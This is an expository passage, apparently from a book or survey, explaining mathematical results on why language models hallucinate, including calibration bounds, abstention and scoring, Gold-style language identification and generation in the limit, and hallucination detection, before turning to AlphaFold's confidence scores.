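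Calibration for a program that generates text can be defined by grouping together all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if it and the source give each group the same total probability. For example, a model might repeat the statements it has seen as often as they occur in the source, and spread the remaining 20 per cent of its probability evenly over every unseen combination of name and date. The unseen combinations form one group, which gets 20 per cent from both the model and the source, so the model is calibrated. But almost all of the model's 20 per cent goes to false dates, while all of the source's goes to true ones.

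The theorem states that, for any training method, with probability at least 1 − *γ*,

*hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n).*

- The hallucination rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- *MF* is the share of the *n* training statements that occur exactly once. Kalai and Vempala call such statements monofacts.
- *Mis* is the model's miscalibration, meaning the amount of probability it would have to move to become calibrated.
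- *e^(−s)* is an upper limit on the number of facts divided by the number of possible falsehoods.
- The last term allows for luck in the sampling.

For a perfectly calibrated model trained on a million statements, with a monofact share of 20 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, the last term is 0.6 percentage points. If there are a million falsehoods for every fact, as there might be for who ate what and where, the term before it is only 0.03 points, and the model must hallucinate at least 19.3 per cent of the time. Birthdays have only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so that term grows to 82 points. This is more than the monofact share, so the theorem no longer sets a minimum rate of hallucination.

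The theorem also does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors and publishers list their works in many places, so few titles should occur only once in the training data, yet chatbots have often made up references. A court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. They suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

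### Telling true statements from false ones

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues derives the result from a more general one, which compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the source and the other half are errors picked evenly from all possible errors. Any language model can take this test. It marks an item valid if it gives that item a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Its rate of generating errors then satisfies

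*error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration at a single threshold, 1/|*E*|. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source give to statements with probability above that threshold.

For one person with an unknown birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. Suppose the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks every date as invalid. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

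The proof treats the two ways to fail the test separately. A false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice that share. A valid statement below the threshold has half the probability in the test that it has in the source. If the model is calibrated, it puts as much total probability below the threshold as the source does. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of this can go to valid statements, because each gets no more than 1/|*E*|, so the rest goes to errors.

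Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If it were large, we could improve the model's fit to its training text by multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. A model that has finished training should have no such easy improvement left. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and became less so after the later training that made it more helpful and accurate.

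The comparison also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. A trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from only the previous two, has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The last two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model can't use the pronoun to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Although the data support the right answer, it will choose wrongly at least half the time, however much text it has learned from.

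For birthdays, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list. Nothing in the training data depends on an answer that is absent from them, so the proof can treat the missing birthdays as if someone drew them from a hat after training had ended. If *sr* is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, then with 99 per cent probability

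*error rate ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.*

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates the theorem with an example in which 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, so a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of them. This figure is an approximation for very large training sets. With a million examples, the third term lowers the bound by 11.8 points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate for a calibrated model is only 7.7 per cent. With a billion examples, that minimum rises to 18.9 per cent. A calibrated model can also keep its error rate close to 20 per cent. With a million examples, one that memorises every answer it has seen and otherwise picks all dates with equal probability has an error rate of at most about 21 per cent.

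### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these predictions on models whose training data they controlled. Each fact in their first experiment was a list of six items about a film: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They repeated some facts more than others to vary the share that occurred only once (monofacts). They then trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. As the monofact share rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. It did not reach 100 per cent because miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the monofact share.

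This supports the predicted trend, but missing facts did not cause all of the errors. The year comes after the genre in each list, so a bigram model picks the year from the genre alone. It can give the wrong year for a film whose full entry was in its training data, much as the trigram model loses the pronoun.

Their second experiment used 10,000 invented biographies and four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family. Again, models hallucinated less when fewer facts occurred only once. Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating a small part of the training data. When they repeated 5 per cent of it ten times in the last stage of training, the smallest T5 model hallucinated about 40 per cent less. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same, although it would have kept improving without the repetition. The GPT-2 models,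 whose basic design is closer to that of today's chatbots, hallucinated more after late repetition. Early repetition reduced their hallucinations, but only by 8 to 10 per cent.

Repeating a few facts in training makes a model overconfident about them, so it states them more often and rare facts less often. The model becomes no better at telling whether a rare claim has support. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model may keep bringing up the repeated facts. They leave open whether repetition would make it harder to learn rules, such as those for adding 17 and 38.

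### Giving up calibration

Under the theorems, calibrated models hallucinate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, giving up calibration does not help if the model still innovates, which they define as giving any probability to statements outside its training data.

Their proof is short and does not use calibration. Let *K* be the largest possible number of facts and |*U*| the number of possible statements that are not in the training data. Assume that these unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. At most *K* of them are true, so each is true with probability at most *K*/|*U*|. Any unseen statement that the model might produce is therefore false with probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|, and so the model sometimes produces a falsehood.

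A model that produces one falsehood in a billion statements would hardly matter, so they also prove a bound on the rate. With probability at least 1 − *γ*, the model's hallucination rate is at least

*(probability it gives to unseen statements) × (1 − K/(γ|U|)).*

If there are at most 1,000 facts and 10 million unseen statements, each unseen statement has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. With *γ* at 0.01, the second factor is 0.99. A model that produces new statements 5 per cent of the time therefore hallucinates at least 4.95 per cent of the time. More data does not change this as long as the model keeps producing new statements at the same rate. By contrast, one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound no longer implies a minimum hallucination rate when the training set is large enough.

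Das and Srivastava also trained simple models on customer reviews. These models pick each word based on the few words before it. They counted an output as a hallucination if a judge, either a person or a language model, decided that it could not be a review. The rates of innovation and hallucination were close. However, such simple models often produce garbled text when they depart from their training data, and the judges did not check whether anything in the reviews was true. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a fluent new sentence is likely to be false.

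### What counts as a fact, and what the theorems assume

Kalai and Vempala assume "regular facts", meaning that, given the training data, every unseen statement has the same chance of being true. No pattern in the data favours one new claim over another, so no new claim has support, and a model that presents a specific one as known is fabricating. The theorems show how often such claims turn out false, but they do not show that going beyond the data always means making things up. Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem uses a similar assumption, a uniform weighting that gives every untasted bowl of oats an even chance of tasting good.

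The assumption fails for arithmetic. When a model that has learned to add prints 14159 + 26535 = 40694 for the first time, it is innovating in Das and Srivastava's sense, and the sum is correct. Kalai and Vempala exclude such cases from their theorem and state that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts.

Das and Srivastava also allow a weaker assumption, under which an unseen statement may be up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement. Their first result then holds with probability at least 1 − *rK*/|*U*|. In the example with 1,000 facts and 10 million unseen statements, suppose a pattern in the data makes one unseen statement certain. Its probability is 1 and the average is at most 1 in 10,000, so *r* must be at least 10,000. The guaranteed probability is then zero, so the result guarantees nothing when the data fully support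 an unseen statement.

Even birthdays don't satisfy the strict version of the assumption, because anyone who knows Einstein's birthday can rule out the other 364 dates for him. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each person's birthday as a separate question.

In this framework, as Das and Srivastava point out, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training data has some chance of producing. If the source is Wikipedia, everything in Wikipedia counts as a fact, including its mistakes, and anything else counts as a hallucination, including true statements that no article makes. Even an invented date counts as a fact if it happens to match an article the model never saw. The theorems are therefore about whether a statement agrees with the source, not whether it is true or whether the model had evidence for it.

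Das and Srivastava note that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination even if the model continues to innovate. For birthdays, someone with access to a birth register could remove the false dates and keep the rest. Someone with only the training data could check whether a date appears there. That would show whether the model had grounds for the date, but not whether the date is correct.

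### How abstention escapes the bound

None of these results makes hallucination inevitable, as Kalai and Vempala themselves say. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates. It answers questions stored in a database, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, uses a calculator for sums like 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

The program can avoid errors despite the bound because it is badly calibrated. Suppose the source always answers birthday questions, and 20 per cent of its answers concern people absent from the training data. A model that abstains on exactly those questions says "I don't know" 20 percentage points more often than the source, so its miscalibration *δ* is 20 points. The theorem's minimum error rate is then 20 per cent minus *δ*, which is zero.

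Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data does not by itself prevent fabrication. If one in ten birthday questions in the data is answered "I don't know", a calibrated model learns to give that answer about as often. When it instead gives a date for a birthday it has never seen, it is still guessing. To avoid fabrication, it must say "I don't know" whenever it hasn't seen the answer, however common that response is in the data.

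Abstaining is the right policy under these assumptions, since all 365 dates fit the data and a careful learner abstains when the rules that fit the data disagree. But the model has to detect that it lacks the answer, which may depend on whether it recognises the name as unfamiliar. An instruction to abstain is sometimes enough. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such an instruction reduced hallucination to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 test items, although both models wrongly abstained on 10 per cent of the answerable ones. But DeepSeek-V3 gave its three dates despite a similar instruction.

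Those three dates suggest that a model could detect its own guesses by answering the same question more than once. If it picks dates evenly at random, two independent answers agree only once in 365 times, so disagreement is a good sign that it is guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence that the date is right, because a model can give the same wrong date every time.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

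Later training could teach models to abstain, but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular language-model tests mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that marking, even a blind guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer lost more than 1/364 of a point, the guess would score worse on average.

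They propose that test-setters choose a confidence level *t* and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A correct answer still earns 1 point and an abstention nothing, but a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above *t*. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the 2026 *Nature* version by Kalai and colleagues.) A model that is 60 per cent sure of a date has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. One that is 85 per cent sure has an expected score of 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.4, so it should answer. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the penalty is 9 points.

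Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025 to see how scoring affects the choice between them. They then added a consistency check, in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores per question when the instructions included nothing about scoring.

| Model | Wrong answers cost 0, no check | Wrong answers cost 0, with check | Wrong answers cost 1, no check | Wrong answers cost 1, with check |
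|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also removed some right ones. For every model, a developer would reject the check if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they subtracted a point for each error.

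When the questions stated the scoring rule, a version of the check helped at every penalty tried. With no penalty, the models were told to always answer, so the check picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They answered too often even though they had been told the penalty for a mistake, so clear instructions alone did not prevent overconfidence.

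The experiment shows that ordinary accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It does not show how much of the hallucination in today's chatbots comes from developers trying to raise these scores. Developers do not always put them first, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions lowered its accuracy on the same questions.

Stating the penalty in the question also makes the test less like ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because people who ask a chatbot for a date rarely say how sure it should be. A scheme that allows only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions also has no obvious place for a vaguer claim. A model with good grounds for placing Kalai's birthday in autumn, but not on any particular day, should be able to answer "in autumn".

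## Learning a language from correct examples only

People constantly produce correct sentences they have never heard before because a language follows rules, whereas nobody can work out a stranger's birthday. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can discover about a language's rules when every example it sees is correct. A language model faces a similar task in pretraining, since few of its training sentences are labelled as wrong.

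### Gold's game

Gold treated a language as a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The learner has a list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one of them as the target and shows the learner strings from it, one at a time. The adversary may show the strings in any order and repeat them, but it must eventually show every string in the target. It never shows a string from outside the target, and it never tells the learner whether a guess was right.

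After each example, the learner outputs a candidate as its guess. It identifies the target in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some step onwards. It does not have to detect when it has reached that step.

Only membership matters in this game, so numbers can stand in for strings. Suppose the candidates are:

- all the integers
- for each *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the integers from −*n* upward.

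The language "from −3 up", for example, contains −3 and every larger integer. If the examples so far are 4, −1, 0, 7 and −3, the target could be "from −3 up", "from −4 up", any language that starts lower still, or all the integers. A cautious learner guesses the smallest of these, "from −3 up". If the target has a lowest number, this learner is right as soon as that number appears. If the target is all the integers, it is wrong at every step. A learner that always guesses "all the integers" is right only when that is the target.

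No other method does better, even with unlimited computing power. The adversary first shows 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the learner guesses "from 0 up". The learner must eventually guess this, because otherwise it would fail if that were the target. The adversary then shows −1 and continues with larger numbers until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. In all, the adversary shows every integer, so the target is all the integers, but the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often.

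In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which collections of languages a learner can identify. Every language in the collection must have a tell-tale, which is a finite set of strings from the language such that no smaller candidate inside that language contains them all. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) describes the tell-tale as a "finger-print". The learner also needs a way to find the tell-tales. The number −3 alone is a tell-tale for "from −3 up", because every candidate that contains −3 also contains everything above it. "All the integers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits inside a smaller candidate. If we delete "all the integers" from the list, the cautious learner can identify every remaining language.

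Even then, the learner can never confirm that it has finished, because the next example may be lower than all the others. The same can happen with only two candidates.

### New and valid without knowing the rule

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's game but changed the learner's task from naming the target to producing a string that belongs to it and has not yet appeared among the examples. The learner generates in the limit if it always succeeds from some step onwards.

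With the integers, the learner can add one to the largest number it has seen, and this works from the first example. After 4, −1, 0, 7 and −3, it produces 8. Every candidate that contains 7 also contains 8, so 8 is valid whichever language is the target. The learner can't tell whether −4 belongs to the language, but it doesn't need to know that to produce a valid number. 8 is a justified generalisation by the unanimity rule from the bowls of oats, applied here to an infinite list of candidates.

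Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered first, second, third and so on. The obvious method, generating from the first language on the list that contains all the examples, fails when a language that is too large comes early. If "all the integers" comes first on the list and the target is "from −2 up", no example rules out "all the integers", and the learner may go on producing invalid numbers for ever.

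Their method looks for critical languages, which contain all the examples and lie inside every earlier language on the list that also contains them. At step *t*, the learner considers the first *t* languages and generates from the last critical one. Suppose the list runs "all the integers", "from 0 up", "from −1 up", "from −2 up" and so on, and the target is "from −2 up". Once −2 has appeared, the second and third languages are ruled out. "All the integers" is critical because nothing comes before it, and "from −2 up" is critical because it lies inside "all the integers". "From −3 up" and the languages after it are not critical, because they do not lie inside "from −2 up", so the learner generates from the target.

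The method works in general because examples eventually rule out every earlier language that lacks part of the target. From then on the target is critical, and any later critical language lies inside it. The learner can safely generate from the last critical language without knowing which language is the target.

### Valid but unsupported strings

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee covers some collections in which no new string ever has full support. In one of their examples, each candidate is an evenly spaced sequence of numbers plus a finite set of extra numbers. A learner can succeed by taking the two largest numbers seen so far, *i* and *j*, and continuing their spacing to get 2*j* − *i*. The table shows what happens if the target contains 0, 10, 20, 30 and so on, plus the extra numbers 4 and 25.

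| Latest example | Two largest so far | Output | In the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (after 4) | 4 and 25 | 46 | no |
| 0 | 4 and 25 | 46 | no |
| 10 | 10 and 25 | 40 | yes |
| 20 | 20 and 25 | 30 | yes |
| 30 | 25 and 30 | 35 | no |
| 40 | 30 and 40 | 50 | yes |

From the last row onwards, the two largest numbers are always multiples of ten, so every output is valid. But for any number that has not appeared, some candidate contains all the examples so far but not that number. For instance, the examples so far might all be extra numbers, and the evenly spaced part might start at 51. The learner therefore can never tell from the examples and the list of candidates alone whether its next output is valid. A further assumption, such as that extra numbers are rare, could make 50 probable. Without such an assumption, a learner that presented 50 as known would be fabricating, even though it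 would make no more mistakes.

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, strengthened the guarantee. Their learner stops making mistakes after a certain number of different examples, whatever their order, but that number depends on the target, which the learner isn't given. For finite lists of candidates, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that a number fixed in advance is enough. After that many different examples, the learner can produce valid new strings forever.

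### Validity and breadth

The "largest plus one" learner never goes below the largest number it has seen, so once 0 or a positive number has appeared, it will never produce a negative number, even if the target contains infinitely many. If the smallest number it has seen is −3, it could also safely fill gaps in the examples by producing −2. Producing −4 would be risky, because −4 is invalid if the target is "from −3 up".

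Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every learner faces this trade-off between validity and breadth (how much of the language it covers). Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that the trade-off is unavoidable for some collections, using almost the same collection of integers. In their setting, the examples stop at some point and the learner keeps generating for ever. It must then produce only finitely many invalid strings, and its outputs and the examples must together cover the whole target language.

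The adversary again begins with 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the target is "from 0 up", the learner must reach a point at which, if cut off, it would produce only finitely many negative numbers. The adversary then shows −1 and continues as if the target were "from −1 up", until the learner, if cut off, would produce only finitely many numbers below −1. The adversary repeats this for −2, −3 and so on, eventually showing every integer. However long the game has lasted, at some later moment the learner, if cut off, would miss infinitely many negative numbers.

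Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, found a similar conflict when the examples are random draws from the target language. As the training set grows, an ideal model's possible outputs would come to match the unseen part of the language exactly. They proved that a large class of models, including next-token predictors, can't achieve this for any collection of languages that learners can't identify. Unlike the calibration bounds for birthdays, this result sets no minimum error rate. A model that only produced the sentence "I am a language model" would never hallucinate, as they point out, but it would have almost no breadth.

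A learner can sometimes achieve full breadth with few mistakes. Charikar and Pabbaraju describe a collection made up of the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of all the others. A learner can ignore the examples and produce 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, which covers the whole target with at most one mistake. But it can't tell whether it made a mistake, or which number was wrong, because a number missing from the examples so far may still appear.

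A learner can eventually stop making errors and still cover a large part of a language. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, cite a result by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei that a learner can cover at least half of the target for every countable collection. Half is the most a learner can guarantee, because it may not repeat the examples. In the integer game, the adversary could show −1, −2, −3 and so on in order, with only an occasional positive number. A learner that took no risks could then produce only positive numbers, which make up half of the integers.

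### Checking a generator from correct examples

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study whether a checker can catch the errors that a broad generator makes. They treat each candidate language as a possible world and each string as a statement, so the target language contains exactly the true statements. A generator hallucinates if it can output any string outside the target.

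Karbasi and colleagues' detector receives true statements one at a time. It can check whether a string belongs to a candidate language and whether the generator can produce that string. After each example, it must determine whether all the generator's possible outputs are valid, and it succeeds if its answers are correct from some step onwards. Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can succeed for a collection of candidate languages if and only if a learner can identify the languages in that collection.

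One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. With "all the integers" removed from the list, the cautious learner can identify the target. Suppose the generator produces every integer from −2 up. The detector takes the learner's latest guess and checks more and more integers for one that the generator can produce but the guessed language lacks. If the target is "from −3 up" and the examples so far are 4 and −1, the learner guesses "from −1 up" and the detector wrongly flags −2. Once −3 appears, the guess is correct and the detector never flags −2 again. If the target is instead "from −1 up", the guess stays the same and the detector keeps flagging −2.

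The other half of the argument uses a detector to identify the target language. The learner discards every language that is missing any of the examples. It then runs the detector on each remaining language, treating that language as a generator's output, and guesses the first one on the list that passes. If the target is "from −2 up", the examples eventually rule out "from 0 up" and "from −1 up", which are too small. The detector eventually rejects "all the integers", which is too large, and the learner settles on "from −2 up". A detector that worked for the full collection would therefore let a learner identify every language in it, which is impossible.

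The adversary can also defeat a detector directly. Suppose the generator can produce every integer. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports an error, which it must eventually do because the target could be "from 0 up". The adversary then shows −1 and waits for another report, then does the same with −2, and so on. In the end it has shown every integer, so the generator was valid and the detector raised infinitely many false alarms.

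Many infinite collections do allow detection. One contains the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the target, so a detector exists. (Karbasi and colleagues mention this collection as an impossible case, but their own theorem implies the opposite.)

### The value of labelled errors

Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the examples include errors marked as such. In this second version of the game, the adversary goes through all possible strings and correctly labels each one valid or invalid. The detector passes the generator until it finds a string that is labelled "invalid" and that the generator can produce. From then on, it reports an error.

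If the target is "from −3 up" and the generator can produce every integer, the label on −4 reveals the error. A valid generator never triggers an alarm, so an alarm is conclusive. A pass only means that no error has turned up yet. If the generator's only error is −1,000,000, the detector will keep passing the generator until that number comes up, however many others it has checked.

Kalavasis and colleagues showed that labelled errors also remove the conflict between validity and breadth. A learner given −3 as valid and −4 as invalid can identify the target as "from −3 up". It can then produce every number in the language without risking an invalid one.

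Both papers connect these results to the later stages of training, in which people or programs give a model feedback on its answers. The comparison is reasonable, but the theorem assumes that every label is correct and that every string eventually gets one. Human raters make mistakes and see only a tiny fraction of what a chatbot could write. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it could still work if some labels were wrong. In mathematics, a program that checks proofs can supply some of the labels.

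Correct statements can sometimes rule out false ones. They can't always do so in the integer game, because some candidate languages contain others, and no correct example can rule out a language that is too large. But if the set of true statements contains every claim or its denial, the denial of any false claim will eventually appear among the examples, and a detector only has to wait for it. Some ordinary text works this way, since a sentence that gives Canberra as the capital of Australia also rules out Sydney, but people don't write down the denial of every falsehood a chatbot might invent.

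### Judging a single statement

Karbasi and colleagues' theorem concerns a generator's whole output, which may be infinite. For a single string, correct examples are enough, because the detector can output "invalid" until the string appears among them. If the string is in the target language, it will eventually appear, and the verdict will be correct from then on. If it isn't, the verdict is correct from the start. A similar rule works for any finite set of outputs, with the detector outputting "invalid" until all of them have appeared.

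This rule meets the formal standard, but it is useless at any given moment because it rejects every true statement that is not yet among the examples, including 8 after the learner has seen 7. If the lowest number after a million examples is −3, the rule rejects −7. That rejection may be correct, or the next example may show that it is wrong.

Real answers have a length limit, so a chatbot has a finite number of possible outputs and the impossibility theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. But the waiting rule doesn't help, because no training set will ever contain all the true answers.

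A checker for the integer game can do much better if it tests whether the examples support a claim instead of whether the claim is true. When the lowest example is −3, it can answer "valid" for −3 and everything above, and "I don't know" for everything below. Every verdict is correct when the checker gives it. This works because the candidates are so simple that it is easy to see what they all have in common. With a long list of complicated languages, checking even a single claim could mean testing it against every candidate that fits the examples.

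### Errors that never stop

Some results imply that errors can go on for ever. For example, Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved that any language model errs infinitely often in some possible world. They take any list of models that a computer could print one after another, and number all possible questions. They then define a world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from the first model's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from the first two models' answers, and so on. The seventh model, for instance, is wrong about question 7 and every later question. A computer could work out the right answers in this world by running the models, so the errors don't arise because the truth is uncomputable.

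The proof constructs its world from the models' own answers, so it doesn't measure how often they err in the real world. It also counts any output other than the right answer as an error, including "I don't know", so it doesn't show that a model has to fabricate.

Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025 that these inevitable errors can be made statistically negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough. For example, suppose users ask question *k* with probability 2^(−*k*), and a model is wrong about every question after the thirtieth. It is wrong about infinitely many questions, but the chance that a user asks one of them is 2^(−30), about one in a billion. The proof therefore matters much less in practice, although the amount of data needed can be very large. For birthdays, the data must include nearly every birthday anyone will ask about.

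The rate of errors therefore matters more than whether they ever stop. Panigrahi and colleagues define a learner's hallucination rate as the long-run share of steps at which its output is invalid. For any rate above zero, up to 100 per cent, they find a collection of languages for which that rate is the lowest a learner can achieve. For another collection, errors never stop but their rate falls to zero. They also prove that for some collection the adversary can prevent a learner from ever producing a valid string.

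The collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers has this last property. At each step, the adversary only has to show a new number that the learner hasn't produced. The target is the set of numbers the adversary shows, so every output of the learner falls outside the target. This resembles Wolpert's universe, in which experience doesn't help anyone predict new cases.

All these collections are uncountable, so their languages can't be numbered. The languages that a grammar or computer program can define form a countable collection, because the programs can be numbered. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem covers that collection, so the hierarchy of rates has little direct bearing on chatbots.

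Allowing rare errors can let a learner cover more of a language, even for countable collections. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, studied an adversary that permanently withholds part of the language. If the adversary reveals only 2 per cent of the language, the best earlier result guarantees 1 per cent coverage for a learner that must eventually stop making errors. If the learner may keep making errors at a rate that falls to zero, its guaranteed coverage approaches 100 per cent as the adversary reveals less.

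In the integer game, occasional gambles increase breadth. At most steps, the learner produces the smallest number from 0 up that neither it nor the adversary has used. At steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it produces the next unused negative number. If the target is all the integers, the learner and the adversary together eventually cover every one. If the target is "from 0 up", every gamble fails, but there are only 19 in the first million steps. The learner can't find out from correct examples whether those 19 numbers are invalid. It can check that each was lower than anything the adversary had shown, so it could have labelled them as guesses.

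## AlphaFold: whether an untested protein structure counts as knowledge

AlphaFold, a series of Google DeepMind programs that predict the shapes of proteins, indicates how uncertain its guesses are by attaching a confidence score to every part of its output. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and most proteins fold into a shape that largely determines what they do in the body. Finding a shape by experiment is slow and expensive. By 2020 the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, held about 170,000 structures. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million, and two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

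Most scientists who use AlphaFold's predictions accept them without testing them. In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova (2024) asks whether an untested prediction can be scientific knowledge.

### From a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold starts from the order of a protein's amino acids. It searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two positions have tended to change together during evolution, the amino acids there probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one often requires a matching change in the other. The program combines such clues in a table with an entry for every pair of positions, and a neural network refines the table in many steps.

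AlphaFold 3 then places the atoms by diffusion, a method also common in image generators. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. In training, a computer takes a known structure, shifts its atoms at random and adjusts the network until it can recover the true positions. Small shifts teach it local chemistry, such as bond lengths, and large ones teach it overall shapes. To predict a new structure, the program starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. The developers usually generated 25 structures for each target and kept the one with the highest confidence.

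Every structure generated this way has sharp local detail, even where the network is uncertain about the positions. A well-formed helix therefore looks the same whether or not the data support it, like the invented details in a medical scan.

### What the confidence score means

AlphaFold's score for each amino acid, the pLDDT, predicts how well that part of the structure would do on a test called the LDDT. The test compares distances between nearby atoms in the predicted structure with the true distances. It finds the share of distances that are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and averages the four shares.

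Suppose four atoms really lie 6, 8, 10 and 12 Å from a given atom, and the prediction puts them at 6.3, 8.8, 11.5 and 17 Å. The errors are 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å. One distance in four passes at the strictest tolerance, two at the next, and three at each of the other two. The average pass rate is 56 per cent, so the score is 56.

Nobody knows the true distances in an untested protein, so a separate part of the network estimates the score. It learned to do this from AlphaFold's predictions for proteins with known structures, where the real score could be calculated. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) gives the usual bands: 90 or more is very high confidence, 70 to 90 high, 50 to 70 low, and below 50 very low. A pLDDT of 90 means that the program predicts a score of about 90 on the distance test, not that the structure has a 90 per cent chance of being right. The score also measures only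 local accuracy, so both halves of a protein can score above 90 even when the angle between them is wrong. AlphaFold reports a separate estimate for errors of that kind.

Abramson and colleagues checked the confidence scores on 8,856 complexes (molecules bound together) whose structures appeared after the training data ended in September 2021, and found that higher scores went with higher accuracy. In one complex, AlphaFold 3 gave high scores to two contacts between chains that it had predicted well, and its lowest scores to two that it had got almost entirely wrong. But the check included proteins similar to those in the training data, and only proteins whose structures experimenters had managed to determine. It is therefore weaker evidence about unusual proteins and those with no stable shape.

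### Blind tests and known data

Since 1994 a competition called CASP has tested structure prediction every two years. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have found or will soon find, but have not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Abramson and colleagues later tried AlphaFold 3 on ten RNA molecules from the 2022 round. On average it beat the best AI-based entry but not the best entry aided by human experts.

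Many scientists think that a successful prediction supports a theory more than an equally good fit to data its author already had. The philosopher William Whewell defended this view in the nineteenth century, and John Stuart Mill rejected it. Whewell's side can point out that someone who knows the results can adjust a theory to match them. The contrived spring formula, for example, can match any reading at 300 grams if we choose the right value of *c*, so a match there doesn't support the formula. A neural network has a huge number of adjustable parameters and might fit every training structure without learning anything that holds for other proteins, but no one can adjust it to fit an unpublished structure.

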